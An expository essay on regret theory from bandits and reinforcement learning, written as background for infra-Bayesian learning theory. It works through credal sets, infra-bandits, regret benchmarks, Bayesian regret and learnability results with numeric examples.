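# Regret theory from bandits and reinforcement learning as preparation for infra-Bayesian alignment research

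## Agents, environments and what an infra-Bayesian learnability claim says

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose hypotheses describe only some features of the world. Vanessa Kosoy developed it with Alexander Appel as part of a research programme in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The theory grew out of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and observing the results. It uses that field's main measure of performance, regret, which is the amount by which an agent's expected reward falls short of a stated benchmark.

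One of the theory's basic results is that *every countable class of infra-bandits is learnable*. To check that sentence a reader has to know what an environment and a policy are, how a lifetime of losses becomes a single number, what a bandit is and what "infra" adds to it, and which quantity has to tend to zero, in which limit, before a class counts as learnable. ("Countable" means only that one can number the hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on.)

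### A bird and three levers

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* explains the set-up with a bird that faces three levers. At each time step the bird steps on a lever, and either seeds fall from a feeder or nothing happens. The choice of lever is the action, and whether seeds fall is the observation. Actions and observations both come from finite sets. A history is a finite sequence of action–observation pairs. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation after any history and action. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action, possibly at random, based on the history.

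Suppose the levers release seeds with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. This environment is a bandit, meaning that the distribution of each outcome depends only on the action just chosen. The name comes from the "one-armed bandits" of casinos, and the actions are also called arms. The bird might follow a policy of tossing a coin to choose between levers 1 and 2 at the start, then stepping on the lever with the best record two thirds of the time and on a random lever otherwise. The policy and environment together determine the probability of every history. For example, "Lever 1, nothing" has probability 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.1, because the policy chooses lever 1 with probability 1/2 and the lever then releases nothing with probability 0.2. Each further step multiplies the result by the probability of the next action under the policy and the probability of its outcome in the environment.

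Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and loss is 1 minus reward, so seeds mean a loss of 0 and no seeds a loss of 1. The agent has no fixed lifespan, so its total loss needs weights that shrink over time. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and ℓₜ for the loss at step t, the normalized discounted loss is

L = (1 − γ)(ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …).

The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights sum to one and keeps L between 0 and 1. Roughly, the agent cares about the next 1/(1 − γ) steps. The first thousand steps carry 0.63 of the total weight when γ is 0.999, but only 0.01 when γ is 0.99999. As γ approaches one, any fixed number of exploratory steps adds almost nothing to L, so it is natural to define learning in that limit. A class of environments is learnable if some family of policies, one for each γ, has normalized regret tending to zero on every environment in the class as γ tends to one. Regret is measured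 against the best policy for that environment.

The bird's policy fails this test. Lever 1 ends up with the best record, and the bird then steps on it with probability 2/3 + 1/9 = 7/9. It collects seeds on about 71% of steps, while a bird that knew the probabilities would collect them on 80%, so the learning bird's regret settles near 0.09 however patient it is. Although it has found the best lever, it has not learned in the technical sense, because it never reduces its exploration.

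In another example from the same introduction, a lever on the feeder always gives food unless it was also the last lever used, in which case it gives food with probability 0.5. The best policy alternates between levers and never loses after the start, while a bird that sticks to one lever loses half the time. This problem is no longer a bandit and is naturally described as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the distribution of the next state from the current state and action, a loss function and a discount factor. Here the state is the last lever used. Every environment is a Markov decision process if the whole history is taken as the state, but this helps little because no history recurs, so the agent never sees the same state twice. The useful theorems concern processes whose states do recur.

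### Realizability

A proof that a class of environments is learnable covers only environments in that class. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is one of them. If this assumption is false, a policy with excellent guarantees for the class can fail completely.

Suppose there are two actions, X with loss 0 and Y with loss 1, and two observations, 0 and 1, that don't affect the loss. Let the class contain every bandit with these actions and observations. One policy plays Y while the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to X when the pattern first breaks. In any bandit the pattern soon breaks, and the expected number of steps spent on Y never exceeds about 2.2, so the normalized regret stays below 2.2(1 − γ) and the policy learns the class. But in a very simple world that is not a bandit, where the observations always alternate, the same policy plays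 Y forever and has normalized regret 1, the largest possible. If that world is added to the class, the same problem arises with another regular pattern that no member predicts.

For an agent in the physical world, it seems impossible to make the class so large that it must contain the truth, as Appel and Kosoy (2025) explain in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. An exact Markov description of the world would need an astronomically large number of states, and the world's computational complexity far exceeds that of any agent inside it. There is also a logical difficulty because the world contains the agent. A complete model of the world would therefore contain a complete model of the agent, and the agent could then do the opposite of whatever the model predicted.

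Pathak, commenting online on the argument, accepts that a learner cannot simulate a process more complex than itself but doubts that learning always needs an exact simulation. This doubt is partly justified. The bird does well with three estimated probabilities and no model of the feeder's gears. Similarly, a forecaster who wrongly assumes that outcomes come from a biased coin, and who sees heads and tails alternate, will settle on a probability of one half, which is a tolerable summary. But if the same forecaster sees one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before, the forecasts never settle. At the end of each long run, the forecaster gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that is about to disappear. A wrong model is therefore sometimes good enough, but we cannot tell when from a guarantee that assumes realizability.

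One older remedy is to let the regret bound grow in proportion to the distance between the true environment and the nearest model. Appel and Kosoy object that this usually requires a model that is nearly right in every state, whereas realistic approximations tend to be accurate only in particular regions. Infra-Bayesianism instead weakens the hypotheses.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

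The basic object is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. The agent values each option by its expected payoff under the worst distribution in the set. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduces the idea with Daniel Ellsberg's two urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People typically value a $100 bet on red as highly as one on black within each urn, but they value both bets on the unknown urn less. No single probability of red can produce this pattern, because the values of the red and black bets on any one urn would then add up to $100. If the probability of red from the unknown urn can instead be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst-case chance of winning is 0.4 for either bet, so each is worth $40, while each bet on the known urn is worth $50.

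Requiring credal sets to be closed and convex loses no generality here, because replacing a set of distributions with its closed convex hull leaves every worst-case expectation unchanged. The full theory goes beyond credal sets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses objects that combine a probabilistic part with an offset term, but the regret bounds in Kosoy's thesis and in Appel and Kosoy's paper need only credal sets.

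An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, called a law, permits a set of distributions instead of specifying one. The simplest kind is the infra-bandit, which assigns a credal set to each arm. For the bird, a law might say that lever 1 pays with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, lever 2 with probability exactly 0.7, and lever 3 with any probability at all. The true probabilities may change from step to step within these limits, depending on everything that has happened so far. To evaluate a policy, we imagine an adversary, usually called Murphy, who knows the policy and picks the most damaging distributions that the law permits. Murphy is a way to express caution about what the law leaves open, and nobody has to believe that such an adversary exists.

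Kosoy's traffic example shows why such hypotheses are useful. A city sets its traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a steady average number of leisure trips, but how these divide between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. A law can specify the average number of trips without specifying the split. An ordinary bandit model would also have to include a distribution for the split, and that distribution would be wrong.

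The benchmark for regret against a law is the best reward that the agent could guarantee if it knew the law. Under the bird's law the guaranteed rewards per step are 0.6, 0.7 and 0, so the benchmark is 0.7, from lever 2. This maximin regret is a weaker standard than the usual one, as Kosoy acknowledges. If lever 1 in fact pays 0.9 at every step, a bird that settles on lever 2 gives up 0.2 per step but has no regret under this law. The loss shrinks if the class also contains sharper laws. Several laws can be true at once, and here "lever 1 pays with probability at least 0.85" would also be true. Appel and Kosoy point out that a policy with low regret on every law in the class earns, on average, nearly as much as the best guarantee among the true laws, or more. Its reward therefore depends heavily on which laws the class contains.

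In full, the opening claim is that for any countable list of infra-bandits over the same finite actions and observations, there is a family of policies, one for each γ, such that for every infra-bandit on the list, as γ tends to one, the policy's worst-case loss approaches the lowest that any policy could achieve on it. The true environment only has to satisfy one of these constraints and need not be on the list itself.

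### Why the agenda asks for regret bounds

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series of posts, traces the framework to Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes a 2016 paper by Kosoy and Appel on optimal polynomial-time estimators. Kosoy's 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, describes a hypothetical alignment protocol, built on a version of infra-Bayesianism, that would reliably learn a user's values and act on them.

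Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, calls Kosoy's approach "desiderata-first". Kosoy starts with precise criteria that would make an algorithm safe, then looks for algorithms that provably meet them. The more popular approach starts with an algorithm that might lead to general AI and looks for ways to make it safe. A regret bound suits Kosoy's approach because researchers can state it before choosing an algorithm, and anything they prove from the bound holds for every algorithm that satisfies it.

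Kosoy also argues, in a comment on Byrnes's essay, that any reinforcement-learning algorithm worth the name must have vanishing Bayesian regret (regret averaged over hypotheses with the weights of a prior) for some natural prior. Kosoy thinks this holds for deep reinforcement learning too, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or the rate of convergence. The general claim is hard to dispute if "natural" is read generously. The claim about deep reinforcement learning is a conjecture, and until someone identifies the prior, it gives no usable bound for the systems that companies train. The argument does support treating low regret as a minimum condition of competence. Kosoy is fairly modest about the thesis, saying that much of its significance lies in firmer confidence that infra-Bayesianism is a viable approach.

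### Three grades of claim

Published results about learning vary in strength. The opening claim is of the weakest kind, *learnable in the limit*. It guarantees that regret on each hypothesis eventually vanishes, but not how soon, and the time required may vary without bound across hypotheses.

An example with two levers shows how much this leaves out. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. Under hypothesis k, the right lever gives nothing for its first k pulls and 1 on every pull after that. Under one extra hypothesis, it never gives a reward. Suppose the agent pulls the right lever about 1/√(1 − γ) times, then switches to the left lever for good if it has received nothing. As γ tends to one, this trial period grows past any fixed k but takes up a vanishing share of the agent's lifetime, so the class of hypotheses is learnable. Yet at γ = 0.9999 the trial lasts 100 pulls, so under hypothesis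 100 the agent gives up one pull too early and has a regret of about 0.495. For every γ near one, the agent does about this badly under some hypothesis.

A claim that a class is *learnable at a stated rate* excludes such cases by bounding regret for the whole class at once, usually over a fixed number of steps N instead of a discounted lifetime. For ordinary bandits with K arms, Kosoy quotes a standard bound for the UCB algorithm, which always pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. Rescaling Kosoy's rewards from [−1, 1] to [0, 1] halves the regret, so the bound becomes 4√(KN ln N) + 1.5K. For three arms and a million steps, this limits total regret to about 25,800, or 0.026 per step. Kosoy's main theorem bounds regret for certain structured classes of infra-bandits, including the traffic example. This bound also grows like √N up to logarithmic factors, with a coefficient that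 depends on the dimension and geometry of the class. Appel and Kosoy later reduced the dependence on dimension from quadratic to linear.

The word "learnable" means something different in these papers than in the definition given earlier. Appel and Kosoy call a problem learnable only if some algorithm keeps its worst-case regret over the class, after T steps, within a constant multiple of T^p for some p below 1. A regret of T/ln T fails this test even though the regret per step goes to zero.

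The remaining grade, *impossible to learn faster*, means that for any policy, some hypothesis in the class forces at least a certain regret. For ordinary bandits with rewards between 0 and 1, Kosoy quotes a lower bound of √(KN)/20. With three levers and a million steps, this is about 87, roughly 1/300 of the UCB bound. The two bounds grow at the same rate in N apart from a logarithmic factor, and most of the gap between them comes from the constants.

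Regret lower bounds can be higher for infra-bandits than for ordinary bandits. Kosoy studies laws that confine the average outcome to one side of a plane through a D-dimensional ball. Each law is a single inequality, specified by a direction in space. No policy can keep regret on this family below the order of N^((D−3)/(D−1)). The exponent is 0.5 when D is 5 and 0.9 when D is 21, and it approaches 1 as D grows, so no bound of the form N^c with c < 1 holds for every dimension. Kosoy's √N theorem is consistent with this result because it covers only laws expressed as equations.

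## Expected, worst-case and Bayesian regret

The √N bound for UCB and Kosoy's √N bound for infra-bandits use different definitions of regret. UCB's regret is the shortfall against the best arm, while the infra-bandit's is the shortfall against the best reward the agent could have guaranteed. Definitions also differ in whether they average out luck, whether they average over environments, and whether they count all steps equally or discount later ones. Some of these choices change only a constant, but others determine whether a claim is true.

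### Luck

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, starts from a quantity that removes part of the luck. Write μ(a) for the expected reward of arm a, μ* for the largest of these, and aₜ for the arm chosen at step t. The cumulative regret after T steps is

R_T = Tμ* − (μ(a₀) + μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_{T−1})).

R_T counts each pull at the arm's expected reward rather than the reward received. It is still random, because the agent's choices depend on earlier rewards. Many authors call it pseudo-regret. The expected regret is the average of R_T over all remaining randomness, and a high-probability bound is a level that R_T stays below with probability at least 1 − δ.

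Suppose two levers give one seed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. Over 100 steps, a bird tries each lever once and then stays with the one that gave a seed, tossing a coin if they tie. With probability 0.45 it settles on the worse lever and R_T is 9.9; otherwise R_T is 0.1. The expected regret is therefore about 4.5, although no bird has a regret near 4.5. High-probability bounds show this split, since regret is at most 0.1 with probability 0.55, but the smallest bound that holds with 95% probability is 9.9. If we instead count the seeds collected, the shortfall from 60 can be negative, since a lucky bird on the better lever may collect 65, but the expected shortfall is still about 4.5.

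Each kind of bound implies a looser bound of the other kind. R_T is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it reaches 9.9 with probability at most 4.51/9.9, or 0.456, which is close to the true 0.45. Conversely, if R_T is at most B with probability 1 − δ, then the expected regret is at most B + δT, because regret never exceeds T. Slivkins proves bounds on expected regret this way, choosing δ small enough that δT is negligible.

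Kosoy mentions a second use of "pseudo-regret" in a footnote. Some authors reserve "regret" for a comparison with the arm that gave the most reward in that particular run, and call the comparison with the best arm on average "pseudo-regret". If two levers each give a seed with probability one half, every policy is optimal and R_T is always zero. But over 100 steps the luckier lever would have given about 52.8 seeds on average, so under the stricter convention every policy has an expected regret of about 2.8, which grows like 0.28√T. No agent could avoid this regret without foreseeing the outcomes. From here on, regret in a bandit means the expected value of R_T unless another benchmark is named.

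### Three benchmarks

Even with luck removed, regret can be measured against three different benchmarks. Suppose lever 1 gives a reward of 0.4 on odd steps and 0.8 on even steps, while lever 2 gives 1 on odd steps and 0 on even steps. The agent's law specifies only that lever 1 always gives at least 0.4 and that lever 2 may give anything from 0 to 1. Over 100 steps, the benchmarks are as follows.

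| Benchmark | Its reward | Shortfall if the bird always uses lever 1 (earns 60) | Shortfall if it always uses lever 2 (earns 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy for the known environment | 90 | 30 | 40 |
| Best fixed action in hindsight | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Maximin value of the law | 40 | −20 | −10 |

Kosoy calculates maximin regret by subtracting the lowest expected reward that the policy could receive under the law from the benchmark. Lever 2 might have given no reward, so always using it has a maximin regret of 40, while always using lever 1 has a maximin regret of zero. The negative numbers in the last row are not maximin regrets because they use the reward the policy receives in one lucky environment.

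The order of the three benchmarks does not depend on the particular numbers. Lever 1 earns at least 40 in every environment that this law permits, so the best fixed action does too. A policy with small hindsight regret against every possible pattern of rewards therefore also has small maximin regret. Kosoy makes this point about repeated two-player games, where a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits has regret of order √(KN) if the agent has K strategies, regardless of how many the opponent has. This approach does not help with the traffic lights, because there are infinitely many settings and the reward need not vary smoothly between them.

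Hindsight regret can be positive even when no fixed arm would have earned more. It uses the rewards that each arm offered at each step of the actual history, which Kosoy calls "short-term counterfactuals". On the feeder where repeating a lever halves the chance of food, a bird that stays on lever 1 earns 0.5 per step, while lever 2 offers a reward of 1 at every step. The bird's hindsight regret is therefore 0.5 per step, even though it would also have earned 0.5 per step by always using lever 2.

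### One environment or all of them

Kosoy quotes a second bound for UCB that depends on the gap Δ between the expected rewards of the best and next-best arms. With rewards rescaled to [0, 1], the bound becomes 4K ln N/Δ + 1.5K. The bird's original three levers have a gap of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so this bound limits regret over a million steps to about 560, compared with 25,800 from the √N bound.

A bound like this is instance-dependent because its constants depend on the environment. The √N bound is a worst-case bound because the same constant holds for every environment in the class. The minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve.

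The instance-dependent bound is much better for the bird but can be useless elsewhere. If the two inferior levers are each only 0.001 worse than the best, it allows a regret of about 166,000, although the true regret cannot exceed 1,000 because each wrong pull adds only 0.001. Slivkins shows how to recover a worst-case bound by treating gaps below a threshold ε separately. Arms with gaps below ε add at most εN to the regret in total, and the other arms add at most a constant multiple of K ln N/ε. The two parts balance when ε = √(K ln N/N), and the total is then of order √(KN ln N). For three levers and a million steps, this threshold is about 0.0064. The hardest environments have gaps of roughly this size, because mistakes add little regret when the gap is much smaller and the agent soon finds the best arm when it is much larger.

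An agent that does not know the gap cannot compute the instance-dependent bound in advance. So a theorem that guarantees logarithmic regret in every environment may still not give a designer a numerical bound to rely on.

### From steps to discounts

Bandit theorems usually count regret over T steps, whereas the definition of learnability uses discounted loss. For bandits the conversion is short. Let dₜ be the expected shortfall at step t, and let ρ_T = d₀ + … + d_{T−1} be the expected regret after T steps. Summation by parts gives

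(1 − γ)(d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …) = (1 − γ)²(ρ₁ + γρ₂ + γ²ρ₃ + …).

The left side is the normalized discounted regret. If ρ_T is at most C√T at every T, the right side is at most C(1 − γ)²(√1 + γ√2 + γ²√3 + …). As γ approaches one, the series in the last bracket grows like the integral of √x·e^{−(1−γ)x}, which equals (√π/2)(1 − γ)^{−3/2}. Since √π/2 is about 0.89, the normalized discounted regret is at most about

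0.89·C·√(1 − γ).

An agent that dies after each step with probability 1 − γ lives for exactly T steps with probability (1 − γ)γ^{T−1}, so the right side of the identity is 1 − γ times the average regret over random lifetimes. With C = 10 and γ = 0.9999, the average lifetime is 10,000 steps and the bound is 0.089. An agent that lives for exactly 10,000 steps has a bound of 0.1 per step.

The words "at every T" matter because a discounted agent has 37% of its total weight on steps after the first 1/(1 − γ), so its algorithm must keep working beyond any horizon of that size. UCB, in the form Kosoy gives, takes the number of steps N as an input, and the theorem covers only that N.

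The reverse conversion loses a factor of e. If the normalized discounted regret is ε when γ = 1 − 1/T, then the regret over the first T steps is at most eTε, because each of those steps has weight at least 1/(eT) and no dₜ is negative.

Both conversions rely on the best arm of a bandit remaining available at every step, whatever the agent did before. Suppose instead that an agent must commit permanently at the start to either foraging, which pays 0.3 at every step, or sowing, which pays nothing for 1,000 steps and 1 at every step after that. With γ = 0.999, sowing has a normalized value of 0.37 and is optimal, so an agent that sows has no discounted regret. But it earns 300 less than a forager over the first 1,000 steps.

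Converting regret over T steps into discounted regret can fail more badly. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses an environment from Marcus Hutter in which going left at the first step leads to heaven, with no further loss, and going right leads to hell, with a loss of 1 at every step. If an agent goes right, the best fixed action in hindsight beats its choices only at the first step, because all actions in hell are equally bad. Its hindsight regret is therefore 1 at every T, which satisfies the condition with C = 1. The formula then gives a discounted regret close to zero, but the agent's normalized regret against the optimal policy is 1, the largest possible.

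Changing the benchmark to the best policy for each T corrects the calculation, but the agent then cannot satisfy the condition. If the world may be either this one or its mirror image, any first move leads to hell in one of them with probability at least one half, and the regret there is at least T/2. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses the same pair of environments as its example of a trap, an action whose consequences the agent cannot undo. Kosoy (2019) observes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that most known regret bounds for reinforcement learning assume either that the agent's life is divided into episodes or that there are no traps.

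### Averaging over a prior

A worst-case bound gives every hypothesis equal protection. The alternative is to give each hypothesis h a prior weight w_h, with the weights adding up to one, and to average. If r_h is the policy's regret on hypothesis h, its Bayesian regret is

B = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

This is at most the worst-case regret, since an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers averaged. Now suppose that no r_h is negative. Dropping every term but one can then only reduce the sum, so w_h r_h ≤ B and hence

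r_h ≤ B/w_h.

For example, a Bayesian regret of 0.002 guarantees a regret of at most 0.2 on any hypothesis with prior weight 0.01. A policy can reach this bound. Suppose there are two hypotheses with weights 0.99 and 0.01, and the policy assumes the likelier one is true. If it has no regret on that hypothesis and a regret of 0.2 on the other, its Bayesian regret is 0.002. For a hypothesis with weight 0.001, the same Bayesian regret gives a bound of 2, which is useless because normalized regret never exceeds 1.

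The condition that regret is not negative holds for regret against the optimal policy and for maximin regret, but not for hindsight regret. With the alternating levers, a bird that knew the pattern would earn 90 while the best fixed action would earn 60, so the bird's regret would be −30. A negative regret on one hypothesis could then offset a large positive regret on another.

With infinitely many hypotheses, the weights must shrink towards zero. If hypothesis k has weight 2^{−k}, the twentieth has a weight of about one in a million, and the inequality gives no useful bound for it until the Bayesian regret is below that. A Bayesian bound therefore becomes useful eventually for every hypothesis with positive weight, but later for those with smaller weights. For many problems, the minimax regret equals the best achievable Bayesian regret under the least favourable prior, so the choice of prior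 matters less for worst-case theory than it may seem. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) develops this connection for problems with finitely many actions.

### Should an agent average over laws?

The infra-Bayesian version of Bayesian regret averages maximin regret over a prior on laws. Gelb defined it in August 2025, in a sequel to an earlier introduction, and several readers questioned the definition. One found it strange to assign probabilities to laws but assume the worst case for everything a law leaves open.

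Kosoy replied that the definition follows from how the agent evaluates policies. If the agent has a prior over laws and scores a policy by its average worst-case performance, the Bayesian regret is the gap between that score and the score of an agent that already knew the right law.

Kosoy was then asked what could justify assigning probabilities to laws, since laws are supposed to help when the truth lies outside the hypotheses. Kosoy answered that although no hypothesis describes the world exactly, the class probably contains an informative law that the world satisfies. One could start with a prior that favours simple environments but takes too much computation to use, replace each environment with a manageable law that it satisfies, and carry the weights over to the laws. Kosoy also suggested that the weights could be read as setting how much regret the designer tolerates on each law,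 rather than as beliefs. Complex laws are harder to learn, so the designer gives them less weight and tolerates more regret on them. The resulting regret bound for each law h is B/w_h.

The second reading seems easier to defend. Several laws can be true at once, so the weights on a list of laws cannot in general be the probabilities that each law is the true one, and the inequality holds even when they are not.

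Pathak suggested using credal sets differently, by keeping ordinary regret on ordinary environments and taking the worst Bayesian regret over a set of priors. A set with one prior gives Bayesian regret, and the set of all priors gives worst-case regret. In the example with two hypotheses, letting the weight of the unlikely one range from 0.01 to 0.1 gives a worst Bayesian regret of 0.02. Kosoy objected that this doesn't address non-realizability, and Pathak agreed. No prior over the class gives weight to a world outside it, so adding priors to the set doesn't help.

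Kosoy's generalization uses a credal set over laws, with the average and the worst case over laws as special cases. Kosoy's published regret bounds hold uniformly over a class of laws, so they also hold for any average over that class.

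## When a class of hypotheses is learnable

A regret bound that holds uniformly over a class is more than learnability requires. Learnability concerns a limit, and its strength depends on the order of the quantifiers. Write r(π, h, γ) for the normalized regret of policy π on hypothesis h at discount factor γ. A class is learnable if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each γ, such that for every hypothesis h in the class and every ε > 0 there is a threshold g < 1 with

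r(π_γ, h, γ) < ε whenever g < γ < 1.

The definition fixes the family of policies before the hypothesis, so the agent must use the same policies whichever hypothesis is true. If the order were reversed, every class would be learnable, because one could pick the optimal policy for each h. The threshold may depend on the hypothesis, which makes this a pointwise definition. Uniform learnability requires a single threshold for each ε that works for the whole class.

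### Pointwise and uniform learnability

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* contains an example in which exactly one of N possible actions is correct and earns a reward of 1 each time. The agent can only try the actions one after another, and for any order it chooses, some hypothesis makes it fail N − 1 times. If the actions are 10,000 codes for a lock, an agent that tries the correct code last has a regret of 0.63 at γ = 0.9999 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999999. The class is uniformly learnable because it is finite, and the largest of finitely many thresholds works for every member. But each extra binary digit in the code doubles the number of codes to try, so no useful bound on the agent's errors can depend only on the environment's complexity.

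An infinite class can be learnable without being uniformly learnable. In the earlier class where the right lever pays only after k unrewarded pulls, the agent's regret tends to zero under each hypothesis, but at every γ near one, regret is still almost 0.5 under some hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy's stricter definition excludes classes like this because it requires a polynomial rate over the whole class.

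### One policy for each discount factor, or one for all

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* calls the limit definition "non-anytime" learnability, because the agent may use a different policy for each γ. An anytime version would require a single policy whose regret tends to zero on every hypothesis as γ tends to one. For bandits, a policy that explores less and less often but never stops meets this standard.

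Some classes are learnable only if the policy can depend on γ, even though they contain just one hypothesis. Suppose a bird can either wait, which earns nothing, or settle for good. If it settles after waiting t steps, it gets a seed with probability t/(t + 1) at every step from then on, so its normalized reward is γ^t · t/(t + 1). The best plan is to wait about 100 steps at γ = 0.9999, for a reward of 0.98, and about 1,000 steps at γ = 0.999999, for a reward of 0.998. The optimal policy for each γ has no regret, so the class is learnable. But the optimal reward tends to 1 as γ tends to 1, while a bird with a fixed waiting time t never earns more than t/(t + 1) and a bird that waits forever earns nothing, so no single policy has regret that tends to 0.

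### Heaven and hell

Hutter's heaven-and-hell environment and its mirror image together form the simplest class that is not learnable. Going left at the first step leads to heaven in the first environment and to hell in the second. Later actions make no difference, so a policy's performance depends only on the probability p that it goes left first.

The best policy for each environment has no loss, so the regret is 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. The two regrets add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Letting p vary with γ doesn't help, because learning the first environment requires p to tend to 1 and learning the second requires it to tend to 0.

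Each environment alone forms a learnable class, so the union of two learnable classes may not be learnable. Whether hell prevents learning depends on which other environments the agent must consider possible. The agent's first observation reveals which environment it is in, but comes one step too late.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also suggests a more lenient standard, which requires the share of decisions that were suboptimal given the history so far to tend to zero. By this standard, an agent in hell has made only one mistake, because no action there is better than any other. This is a fair way to grade an agent's reasoning, but an agent can meet it and still have the largest possible loss.

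### From finite subsets to countable classes

To prove that an infinite class is learnable, it is often enough to look at finite ones. *If every finite subset of a countable class is learnable, then the whole class is learnable.*

1. Number the hypotheses h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. For each n, some family of policies learns the first n hypotheses.
2. Since there are only n of them, we can take the largest of n thresholds. This gives a number gₙ < 1 such that, for every γ above gₙ, the nth family has regret below 1/n on each of the first n hypotheses. Raising a threshold does no harm, so we may assume that the numbers gₙ increase towards one.
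3. For each γ, let the agent use the nth family's policy, where n is the largest number with gₙ < γ. If the thresholds are 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, an agent with γ = 0.9995 prepares for the first three hypotheses. (Below g₁ it may do anything.)
4. To bring the regret on hypothesis h_k below ε, choose a number m that is at least k and at least 1/ε. Once γ exceeds g_m, the agent is prepared for at least m hypotheses, including h_k, and its regret on each is below 1/m, which is at most ε.

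This is a diagonal argument because the agent moves along the list of hypotheses as γ approaches 1. It requires every hypothesis to have a finite position on the list.

The result can fail when the class of hypotheses is uncountable. Suppose the agent guesses a binary digit at each step and then sees the correct one, with a loss of 1 for a wrong guess. Each infinite sequence of digits is a hypothesis. Any finite set of sequences is learnable, because after finitely many steps the sequences have all diverged and the agent knows which is true. By the theorem, every countable set of sequences is learnable too, including the set of all sequences that a computer program can generate.

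The class of all sequences is not learnable. If fair coin tosses determine the digits, every policy guesses wrong with probability 1/2 at each step, so its regret averaged over the sequences is 1/2 at every γ. If the regret tended to zero on each sequence, this average would too. The example has no trap, since a wrong guess affects only one step, but the agent still fails because earlier digits give no information about later ones.

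Other uncountable classes are learnable because their members have more in common. There are uncountably many bandits with three levers, but the same √(KN ln N) regret bound holds for all of them.

### Bayes-optimal policies learn whatever is learnable

The diagonal argument builds its policies from families we must already have. A Bayes-optimal policy minimizes the expected loss averaged over a prior, so specifying one requires only the prior. *If a countable class is learnable, then the Bayes-optimal policies for any prior with no zero weights learn it.* Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proved a version of this for average reward over a fixed number of steps. For discounted loss, the proof runs as follows.

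1. Because the class is learnable, some family of policies has regret tending to zero on each hypothesis.
2. The Bayesian regret of this family also tends to zero. To see this, pick finitely many hypotheses that carry all but ε/2 of the prior weight. The others add at most ε/2 to the average, since normalized regret never exceeds 1. Once γ is close enough to one, the regret on each of the chosen hypotheses is below ε/2, so together they add less than ε/2. This is a special case of the dominated convergence theorem, which lets us exchange a limit and an average when a suitable fixed bound applies.
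3. The Bayes-optimal policies have no more Bayesian regret than this family. Bayesian regret is the policy's average loss minus the average of the lowest achievable losses, and the second average is the same for every policy.
4. The regret on a hypothesis with weight w is at most the Bayesian regret divided by w, so it tends to zero too.

Hutter points out that the existence of some learning policy is the minimum one could require of a class, and the theorem shows that this is enough, even if nobody knows what that policy is.

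Using a Bayes-optimal policy can slow learning down, though. Hutter shows that if some policy has regret at most Δ on every hypothesis, the Bayes-optimal policy has regret at most Δ/w on a hypothesis of weight w. The factor 1/w can matter a great deal. Suppose lever 1 always gives a reward of 0.5, and lever 2 gives either 1 at every step, with prior weight w, or nothing ever. One pull of lever 2 would settle the question. Trying it gains 0.5 for life in the first case and loses 0.5 for one step in the second, so the Bayes-optimal agent tries it only if

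w > (1 − w)(1 − γ).

If w is one in a million, the agent ignores lever 2 until γ reaches about 0.999999. At any lower γ, its regret is 0.5 if lever 2 is the good one. An agent that always tries lever 2 once would have zero regret if lever 2 is good and 0.5(1 − γ) if it isn't. If w is zero, the Bayes-optimal agent never tries lever 2. The theorem therefore excludes zero weights, which is why *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* calls the priors allowed by the theorem "non-dogmatic".

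If the class isn't learnable, the theorem gives no guarantee. For example, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on the two heaven-and-hell environments, the Bayes-optimal agent goes right and has a regret of 1 if the first environment is true. Hutter proves that Bayes-optimal policies are always Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But every policy is Pareto-optimal in this class, because any change in p that helps in one environment hurts in the other.

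A prior can give positive weight to only countably many hypotheses, because at most n of them can have a weight of 1/n or more. Step 4 fails for a continuous prior, such as the uniform distribution over a lever's probability of giving seeds, because each individual hypothesis has weight zero. A weaker result still holds. If the Bayesian regret is B, hypotheses with a regret of at least δ have a total prior probability of at most B/δ. For example, if the Bayesian regret is 0.002, hypotheses with a regret of 0.1 or more have at most 2% of the prior, but the bound doesn't identify those hypotheses.

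Hutter suggests restricting the class to environments with rational or computable probabilities, which come arbitrarily close to all the others. This may be good enough in practice, but the theorem then doesn't cover a lever whose true probability is outside the restricted class. A nearby rational probability is a different hypothesis, and a patient enough agent will eventually collect enough data to reject it. Hutter also says most of the results extend to continuous families under mild differentiability and existence conditions.

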